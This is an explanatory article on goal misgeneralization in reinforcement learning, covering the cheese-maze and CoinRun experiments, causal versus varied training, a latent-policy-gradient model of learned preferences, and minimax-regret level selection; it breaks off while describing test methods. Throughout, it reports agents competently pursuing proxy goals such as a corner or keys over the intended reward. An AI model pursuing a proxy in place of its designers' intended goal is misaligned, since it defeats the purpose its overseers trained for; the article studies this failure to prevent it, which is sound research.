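# Causal understanding or varied training: how learning agents come to pursue the intended goal

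## What is the difference between understanding a goal causally and matching patterns?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a number called the reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers choose the reward to express an intended goal, the thing they want the agent to bring about. But other features of the environment may be present every time the agent is rewarded, and agents sometimes learn to pursue one of those instead. Researchers disagree about what it takes to prevent this. Some think the agent needs a causal model of its reward, which represents what produces the reward as opposed to what merely occurs alongside it. Others think sufficiently varied training is enough.

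Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. The reward is a signal to the training algorithm. It need not appear in the policy, which usually runs without it once training is finished, so knowing what the designers rewarded is not enough to tell what the agent pursues.

The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets while it learns and how often it meets each one. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones it meets in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns to answer questions about weather reports with an average temperature of 10°C, then receives reports from hotter countries where the average is 20°C.

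Under such a shift, a policy can lose its skill and achieve nothing in particular, or it can keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralization, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as competent behaviour "toward the wrong objective". The agent pursues a proxy goal, which required nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but requires different behaviour after the shift. Langosco and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous because a competent agent can steer into arbitrarily bad states, not just cause accidents as an incompetent one would.

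### The mouse and the cheese

Suppose that a mouse in a maze receives a reward whenever it reaches a piece of cheese. The walls change from one trial to the next, but in training the cheese always lies in the upper right corner. (The example simplifies a maze that Langosco and colleagues built in software.)

The causal graph of this world has three variables: where the cheese is, where the mouse goes, and whether the reward arrives. Arrows run from the cheese's location and the mouse's location to the reward, because the reward arrives if and only if the mouse goes where the cheese is. If the mouse can see or smell the cheese, another arrow may run from the cheese's location to the mouse's. The corner has no arrow of its own because it matters only when the cheese is there.

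In training, the cheese is always in the corner, so the mouse reaching the corner predicts the reward as well as the mouse reaching the cheese. A policy of heading for the corner therefore earns the same reward in every trial as a policy of heading for the cheese, and more trials of the same kind would not favour either. If someone moves the cheese to the lower left, the two policies lead to different places, which makes this a distinguishing situation.

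Moving the cheese is an intervention, a change that someone makes to one variable from outside while leaving the other mechanisms as they were. The mouse's legs work as before, and reaching the cheese still brings the reward. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines causation in terms of interventions, so that A causes B if an outside intervention that changes A would also change B. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses umbrellas to illustrate the difference between correlation and causation. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it.

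An ordinary statistical model records how often things occur together. A causal model adds a graph of what influences what, so it can also predict the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, describe how this works in the standard case, where each variable has a conditional probability distribution given its direct causes. To predict the effect of setting a variable X to x, written do(X = x), one removes X's conditional distribution, fixes X at x, and keeps the other variables' conditional distributions unchanged.

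The notation makes it possible to write down the difference between seeing and doing. P(reward | corner) is the probability of a reward on those occasions when an observer finds the mouse in the upper right corner. P(reward | do(corner)) is its probability if somebody picks the mouse up and puts it there. While the cheese never moves, both equal 1, and the distinction does no work at all. So let the cheese lie in each of the maze's four corners equally often, and let the observer watch an experienced mouse that always walks to it. Summing over the possible places c of the cheese:

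P(reward | corner) = Σ P(reward | corner, cheese at c) × P(cheese at c | corner) = 1

P(reward | do(corner)) = Σ P(reward | corner, cheese at c) × P(cheese at c) = 1/4

The two lines differ only in the last factor. When a mouse walks to the upper right on its own, its position shows where the cheese is, but when somebody carries it there, the chance that the cheese is in that corner is still one in four. The second line applies a formula from Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) for cases where a third variable influences both the supposed cause and the effect. Here the third variable is the cheese's location, and the mouse's habit of following the cheese creates the misleading correlation. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the same effect in artificial agents as policy confounding, in which an agent's policy can itself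 introduce spurious correlations between what the agent observes and the reward it gets.

A reinforcement learner has some protection from such confusions because it acts rather than only watching. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning sometimes estimates the probabilities under do() directly, because the agent's actions are interventions. But those actions intervene only on the agent's own position. In the original maze, the mouse can try every square and correctly conclude that going to the corner brings the reward, but it never sees anyone move the cheese.

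Carey and colleagues describe the same problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin that yields the reward was always at the end of the level during training. They call such a distribution "unfaithful" because the causal graph contains an arrow from the coin's position to the reward, but the data show no statistical dependence between them, since the coin's position never varies. On such data, a method that searches for causes does no better than one that matches patterns, unless it brings in assumptions from outside the data.

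Pattern matching means acting on features that accompanied the reward in training, whether or not they produced it. For example, a mouse with a keen nose might follow the smell of cheese just because smells are easy for it to learn. It would still pass the test when the cheese moved, without understanding anything about causes.

### Three meanings of "causal understanding of the goal"

"Understanding a goal causally" can mean having a model of how the world works, knowing which feature produces the reward, or being motivated to pursue that feature. Arguments about goal misgeneralization often conflate these meanings.

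A mouse with a model of its world can predict that a wall will stop it and that a certain left turn leads to a dead end. This is usually called a "world model", though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it applied to everything from learned simulators to video generators. An agent can have such a model even if nobody built one into it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) cites growing evidence of this and extends an earlier proof that one can reconstruct an environment from the actions a capable agent takes when it pursues various goals. As the proof's use of various goals suggests, the same model serves the agent whichever goal it has, so knowing that an agent has the model doesn't tell us much about which goal it will pursue when nobody assigns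 one.

Knowing what produces the reward is more specific. A mouse knows this if it can predict where the reward will arrive after someone moves the cheese. It could not learn this from the original maze, but it might learn it elsewhere, for instance by watching other mice through a glass wall.

The mouse's motivation shows in where it goes. If it has watched the other mice, it might correctly predict that the reward is now in the lower left. But a thousand rewarded runs to the upper right shaped its policy, so it may run there again. It would then be pursuing the corner even though it understands the maze and knows what causes the reward. Describing an artificial agent this way doesn't attribute feelings to it. Its "motivation" can simply mean the outcome that its choices reliably bring about across changed situations, and its "knowledge" can mean the information in its network that supports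 correct predictions.

People can also understand a goal without pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A biologist who knows why humans evolved to like sugar still likes it, and does not start trying to have as many children as possible.

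Friedl and colleagues formalize this point. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every situation available for training. They prove that if two such goals diverge badly in some other situation, and the training procedure does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training, the procedure may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong goal with full competence in new situations. The result does not require the agent to be mistaken about the world.

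However, the lemma shows only that good performance in training doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal, not how often agents fail to learn it. Real training procedures have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit the data equally well, and this bias could happen to favour the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction slightly differently. They define capabilities roughly as understanding the dynamics of the environment, and goals as understanding the reward function. This works for agents that encounter the reward only through training. It works less well once an agent can learn about its reward from other sources, because "understanding the reward function" then describes both the mouse that knows about the cheese and goes to it, and the mouse that knows about the cheese but goes to the corner.

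### The case for causal models and the case for variety

Pearl makes the strongest claim for causal models. He sorts questions into a hierarchy of three levels: seeing (what does a symptom tell me?), doing (what if I take aspirin?) and imagining (would my headache have stopped if I had not taken it?). Answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of passive observation is enough to answer questions about doing or imagining. He argues that coping with changed conditions "requires a causal model of the environment", because correlations alone do not show which mechanism has changed and which have stayed the same.

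Schölkopf and colleagues give a reason why causal knowledge should transfer to new settings. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland differ in their spread of altitudes and in their overall statistics, but temperature depends on altitude in nearly the same way in both countries because a physical mechanism produces it. The reverse relationship, altitude given temperature, lacks that stability. They conjecture that most small changes in the world affect only a few mechanisms. If so, an agent with a causal model can keep most of what it knows and revise the rest. For the mouse, "cheese brings reward" still holds after the move to the lower left, but "the corner brings reward" does not. An agent that can't distinguish the two has no principled way to tell which of its habits to drop. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, similarly describes standard agents as exploiting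 any feature correlated with the reward, causal or not.

The opposing case is that varied training can teach the intended goal without causal understanding. The agent learned to head for the corner because the cheese was left there during training. If the cheese is put in a random place on every trial, that policy mostly fails and training removes it. The agent doesn't need to understand why the corner stopped working. It only needs to have met enough situations in which the cheese is somewhere else, and a large network can learn from a great many. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became rarer in CoinRun as more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that recent agents adapt to a wide range of tasks without explicitly learning or reasoning with causal models. Carey and colleagues favour causal models, but their list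 of reasons against needing them includes that they are hard to learn and that the best systems seem to do without them.

Schölkopf and colleagues ask why we shouldn't just train a huge model on all possible interventions. They answer that nobody can verify in advance that the data are diverse enough, and that if they are not, the error in an unseen situation can be arbitrarily large. This is correct, but a causal method also rests on assumptions about which variables exist and which changes can occur, and these may be wrong. Schölkopf and colleagues can still fairly claim that the causal approach makes its assumptions explicit.

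The two sides may also be describing the same thing. Pearl's barrier separates passive observation from action, and he grants that randomized trials cross it. Placing the cheese at random is a randomized trial. Schölkopf and colleagues describe data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted, rotated or flipped copies of images, as a set of artificial interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent able to cope with a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model, and they add that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn one. Varied training might then be how an agent acquires a causal model, even if no one planned for it to have one.

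The remaining disagreement is about training that isn't varied enough. Suppose the cheese has been placed in every part of the maze but has always been yellow. The mouse no longer confuses cheese with corners, but it may well have learned to run towards yellow things. An advocate of causal models will reply that there is no end to the features that can be correlated with the cheese, so an agent that can't work out for itself what produces the reward can always be misled by another one. An advocate of variety will answer that the only correlations that matter are those that will actually fail when the agent is in use, and that designers can find the features involved and vary them in training.

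## Which goal does an agent learn when several fit its training?

The mouse that runs to an empty corner comes from one of four experiments that Langosco and colleagues present as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. In each experiment, the researchers train an agent where pursuing a proxy goal earns as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, or nearly as much. They then put the agent in a new, distinguishing situation and watch where it goes.

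The environments come from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate a new level for each attempt. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and practised on 100,000 levels with varied layouts, so they could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

### Coins, corners, gems and keys

In CoinRun the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin still influenced its behaviour slightly. The mouse in the first maze experiment likewise ran to its corner and ignored the cheese.

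A second maze experiment removed position as a clue. The reward was now a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and in the test the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting trials in which the red line lay across its path. The agent generalized correctly if the designers wanted yellow things, but misgeneralized if they wanted lines. The reward function was correct for either goal, and nothing in training indicated which one they intended.

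Keys and Chests differs because its proxy, collecting keys, was imperfect even in training. The agent picks up keys and uses one to open each chest, and only the chests bring reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game.

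An agent whose only goal was to open chests would have scored at least as well in training, so a tie between two goals can't be the whole explanation. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because they appeared more often than opened chests. They expect this to be common, since a proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal or give the agent more frequent signs of progress.

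The proxy can also be another agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that earns reward by visiting spheres in the right order. During training, it could do this by following an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected negative reward. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the original report on this agent, adds that it keeps repeating the wrong path after the guide has left, so it is no longer just copying what it sees.

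### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

A low score in a new situation does not alone show that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may have stopped functioning. When Shah and colleagues flipped the guide-follower's view of the world, it lost its competence, but that is no reason to think it had acquired a new goal.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. On one explanation, the path comes from something that is trying to reach some goal. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal behind it. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so one averages over them:

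P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal R) × prior(R), summed over possible goals R

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | device d) × prior(d), summed over possible devices d

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second. The first formula treats the policy as heading for a goal, such as a particular square, and the second treats it as reacting to its surroundings, such as walls and open floor. The definition depends only on the policy's rewards and paths, not on what goes on inside the network.

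They tried the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, where a goal is a square to reach and a device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it. The definition assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path came from an agent when it led efficiently to the goal's old position, and the same probability when it led to the new one. A path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route got 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths by rule rather than taking them from a trained network, so the test shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They concede that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

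The CoinRun experiment used a simpler method that separated two kinds of failure. An agent that died or got stuck counted as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end of the level counted as pursuing the wrong goal. This works well enough in CoinRun, where reaching the end of the level is an obvious candidate for the agent's goal, but it is less useful when nobody can guess the proxy.

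### More than one goal in the same agent

PPO, the training method in these experiments, trains two components of the agent together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic estimated.

To find out what the critic had learned about the reward in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the estimates depended on being at the end of the level or on being further right, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of this wall, but the actor passed through it and kept moving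 right all 114 times it got there.

The critic had therefore learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They point out that a gap between actor and critic could cause problems even if the critic were perfect, because the actor might still learn a different goal. An agent that estimates reward accurately may therefore not act on that estimate in new situations.

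The maze agent's behavior is also mixed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top right five by five squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at some point. The agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. To find out whether this was chance, they tried to predict the outcome from the distance between the corner and the cheese and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

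The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues took the number of steps into account. That is odd for an agent seeking cheese efficiently, because the mouse can't walk through walls, but it makes sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. They also found eleven channels in one layer of the network (sets of numbers laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, they could often make the agent walk to a spot with no cheese. In this sense, the network that ran past the cheese to the corner still represented where the cheese was.

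### Preferences nobody trained

These experiments show that agents learn proxies, but not which proxies to expect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tried to predict this from the agent's training history. Each of their mazes is an eight-by-eight grid containing a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave twelve possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 more agents.

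Brown and Young tested the agents by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and tested each agent on every pair 100 times. The agents had never had to choose between two such objects in training, so they might have behaved erratically or gone for whichever object most resembled their latest goal.

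Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players, to check whether the agents' choices were erratic. Each object gets a score, and the probability that the agent takes A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If an agent's choices went in circles (crosses over rings, rings over diamonds, diamonds over crosses), no set of scores could fit them. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent, but this need not involve anything like deliberation, since an agent that just goes to whichever object looks more like its training goal would also produce a consistent ranking.

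Shape usually outweighed colour in these rankings. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still went for blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also hindered later learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a stronger preference for red and a much weaker one for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the goals could change the result considerably when they shared a feature, but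 made little difference when they had nothing in common.

### How latent policy gradients predict the choice

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten "latent" numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change these numbers.

1. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for the colour and the shape it has and a 0 for the other eight features.
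2. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · S w. Here w holds the ten latent numbers. S is a table called the saliency matrix, which governs how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others.
3. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the same formula divides the probability among the first object, the second and neither.
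4. Simulated training changes w step by step so as to increase P + τ h(P). The first term is success at the current goal. The second, in which h measures how uncertain the outcome is, stops P from rising all the way to 1, since real agents do not succeed every time.
5. The numbers in w at the end of one training stage become the starting point of the next.

The calculation in step 4 has a simple result. The direction in which w moves is always Sᵀφ, which depends only on the features of the current goal. The movement stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If training runs until then, the new latent numbers are

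w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's current value falls below 1/τ, and the rest of the formula spreads that amount over the goal's features. The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface (a hyperplane). Training projects w onto this surface, which means it moves w to the nearest point on it. Training on several goals in turn projects w onto one surface after another.

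A made-up example shows why training history matters. Suppose every feature is equally salient with no spillover, all the latent numbers start at zero, and 1/τ is 2. Training on a red diamond starts with a shortfall of 2, so it adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. If the next goal is a red cross, its value is already 1 because it is red. The remaining shortfall is 1, so training adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross.

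| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row shows three of the effects that Brown and Young observed. Diamonds keep their value because the second stage never changes it, the value of red increases, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had alone. Psychologists who study animal conditioning call the last effect blocking. For example, an animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a bell that rings at the same time.

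In the actual model, features differ in strength, which Brown and Young estimated from the agents' choices. Cross scores 8.9, ring and plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. These strengths account for both the rule and the exception, because most shapes are stronger than every colour but diamond is weaker than red. An agent trained on a red diamond should therefore mainly learn to like red.

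To compare the model with real agents, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained in other ways, many of them with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Its average error, measured by how far the predicted frequencies diverge from the observed ones, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. No model that adds up separate values for colour and shape could get below 0.125. When fitted only to agents trained on a single goal, the model predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

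A version that used only the last training stage did clearly worse (0.204 on the full data), so earlier goals matter. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model (0.153). Order effects therefore appear in particular pairs but contribute little overall, though Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not yet describe them properly. The model also predicts best when it includes cases where the agent reaches neither object. It correctly identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, but in only 79% when Brown and Young removed the "neither" outcome and compared only the two objects.

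The projection formula holds only when training runs to completion with no second object in the maze. The evidence comes from one network architecture, one training method and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once. They argue that so many similar training histories substitute for repeated runs. That is reasonable for the averages, but the result for a single case, such as the red-diamond agent, could be due to chance.

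### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The agent followed colour in Langosco and colleagues' maze, but most agents followed shape in Brown and Young's. Reward can't explain the difference, because in both mazes the training reward was equally compatible with following colour or shape. Shah and colleagues attribute such outcomes to inductive bias and to the random numbers the network starts with. The two mazes don't show which way neural networks are biased in general.

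Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, retrained more than 1,000 agents on versions of the 2022 maze and found that the agents' preference for colour was partly a side effect of how screens encode colour. A computer stores an image as three separate channels, red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line equally well through the red channel or the green one. If it relies on green, it can easily detect a yellow gem but can barely detect a pure red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to a human observer to care about colour.

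Their tests support this fairly well. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, but others still chose the gem, even though their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the particular levels it trains on. In a version with black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

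Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that the original experiment shrank the image before the agent saw it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect what the agent could see. Visibility can't explain all of it, since most agents still took the yellow gem over the red line after the researchers made both objects properly visible.

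Brown and Young's maze differs on nearly all these points. Its red, blue and green occupy one channel each, so no two of them overlap as yellow and red do. Each square measures 16 by 16 pixels, enough to draw a recognizable cross. The original maze had to fit up to 25 by 25 squares into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. At the largest size, each square was less than three pixels across, barely enough to show a shape. The networks were different too. Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to their convolutional networks, a type that earlier research had found to classify images by shape rather than colour. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. Because so many things changed at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any of them. It does count against treating a preference for colour or shape as a fixed property of neural networks, rather than one that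 depends on the particular network, the learning method and the kind of image.

For a given combination of these, the outcome is far from arbitrary. A few distances help to predict when the maze agent will abandon the cheese, and ten latent numbers predict most choices between unfamiliar objects. Regularities like these largely determine which goal an agent learns when the reward fits several. The agents didn't need a causal model of their reward for these predictions to work, but researchers first had to test many agents of the same kind in situations that distinguish between the possible goals. Brown and Young fitted their 57 numbers to about 82,000 comparisons between objects, and those numbers cover only the ten colours and shapes they chose to vary. The saliency matrix would have no row for any other feature of the goal that an agent had learned to follow.

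## How much variety in training does it take, and of what kind?

Predicting which proxy an agent will learn takes a lot of work, and designers would usually rather stop it from learning one. They can try varying the training until pursuing the proxy no longer earns reward, but only some kinds of variety work. In CoinRun, agents trained on many different levels still ran past the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably, and raising that share helped further.

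Rearranging the platforms leaves the coin at the end of the level, so running right still earns the full reward. If the coin is halfway along the level, running right is no longer enough. Varied layouts may even be a precondition for competently pursuing the wrong goal, since an agent must first be able to handle unfamiliar obstacles. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions, which stop working when the level changes.

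Varying the right feature can also fail if the variation is too small. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region in the upper right, which they enlarged from size 1 (always in the corner) to size 16. They tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. The agents did better when trained with larger regions, but they kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the exact corner was no longer a perfect strategy in training once the region was larger than size 1.

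A likely explanation is that placing the cheese within a small region rules out one proxy but leaves another. "Go to the upper right, then look for cheese" fails only when the cheese is outside that region. The agent that Mini and colleagues examined, trained with a region of five by five squares, behaved roughly like this.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out mathematically which levels matter and how many of them training needs. A level is one complete configuration of the environment. In the cheese maze, it consists of the walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. Given an intended goal and a proxy goal, they define two kinds of level:

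- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable reward for the intended goal.

When the cheese is in the corner, the same path is the shortest route to both, so the level is non-distinguishing, and training on it can never penalize a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which perfectly satisfies the proxy goal of reaching the corner but earns no reward.

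Moving the cheese doesn't always help, though. If walls seal it off, every policy earns zero reward, and the level provides no evidence for or against any goal. If walls seal off the corner instead, all policies are equally good at the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. The level then counts as distinguishing because of the word "some" in the second definition, even though a mouse that failed to reach the corner might find the cheese by chance and lose no reward.

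Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the share of distinguishing levels α in training and β in use, with β larger than α. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely sees in training the kind of level it will almost always face in use.

### Why average reward can miss a wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Domain randomization does this with levels drawn from a deliberately broad distribution. Since no real training run finds the exact maximum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training produces a policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

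Their first theorem applies when total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly when in use and falls more than β × C short of the best achievable intended reward.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level and, in the distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

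For example, suppose that a mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns on average

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

A mouse that always goes to the cheese earns 1. If the tolerance is 0.01 or more, training may return either this mouse or one that always goes to the corner. The mouse that goes to the corner earns 0 in environments where the cheese is never there.

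Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem ignores inductive bias and shows only that training could return the wrong policy, not how likely this is. If ε = 0, any positive share of distinguishing levels would rule out the corner policy, because that policy would no longer be optimal. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends partly on how thoroughly it can be trained.

By the same arithmetic, raising α may not be enough. A policy that fails in every distinguishing level loses α on average, so an α above the tolerance ε rules it out. But a policy that fails in only some of these levels loses less. If α is 10% and ε is 0.01, the mouse can still ignore the cheese in a tenth of the distinguishing levels, perhaps whenever the cheese is in one part of the maze.

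### Selecting levels by regret

Regret measures how much a policy loses in a level compared with the best that any policy could do there:

regret(π, θ) = best achievable reward in level θ − reward of policy π in level θ

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst case is as good as possible. It minimizes, over all policies π, the largest average regret that any distribution of levels Λ can produce:

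min over π of [max over Λ of regret(π, Λ)]

In practice, this takes two programs, the agent and an adversary. The adversary selects training levels in which the agent's regret is high, and switches to others as the agent improves in those levels.

The table applies both standards to the example in which 1% of training levels are distinguishing. It adds a third mouse, which goes to the cheese except in a tenth of the distinguishing levels.

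| Policy | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Ignores the cheese in a tenth of distinguishing levels | 0.999 | 1 |

The three policies earn nearly the same average reward. But an adversary that finds the levels where the second or third mouse fails can fill the training with them, and that mouse's average reward then falls to 0.

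The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that minimax regret training excludes the wrong goal. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward for the intended goal is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels it may meet in use. The proof has three steps:

1. The distribution in use is one of those that the adversary could have selected, so the policy's regret in use can't exceed its largest regret.
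2. By assumption, this largest regret is at most ε above the smallest achievable.
3. The smallest achievable is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level can do the best thing in each one.

No step of the argument depends on what the proxy is, so the designers don't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to have been built with a causal model, because it concerns only what the agent does.

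The guarantee rests on a strong assumption, that training has found an approximate minimax regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy. So the assumption is equivalent to saying that the agent does well under every distribution. The theorem is useful mainly because it suggests where to look for training levels. The adversary need not be perfect, because the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the largest regret.

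An adversary that trains the agent on the levels where it earns the least reward can select mazes in which nobody can reach the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such an adversary, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Regret-based adversaries quickly discard unsolvable mazes, which have no regret because no policy could do better.

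### Tests in three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze, each 13 by 13 squares. They adapted two from earlier experiments by Langosco and colleagues and loosely based the third on one of those experiments. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, which can be anywhere, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. In Keys and Chests, most training levels have three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent that collects every key wastes time.

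The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 (one in 100,000) to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They then tested the agents in levels drawn from the generator of distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with two methods that select levels by regret:

- Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly generates new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the collection.
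- ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to the levels it has just used for training, and keeps the changed versions if the agent's regret in them is high. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting square, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

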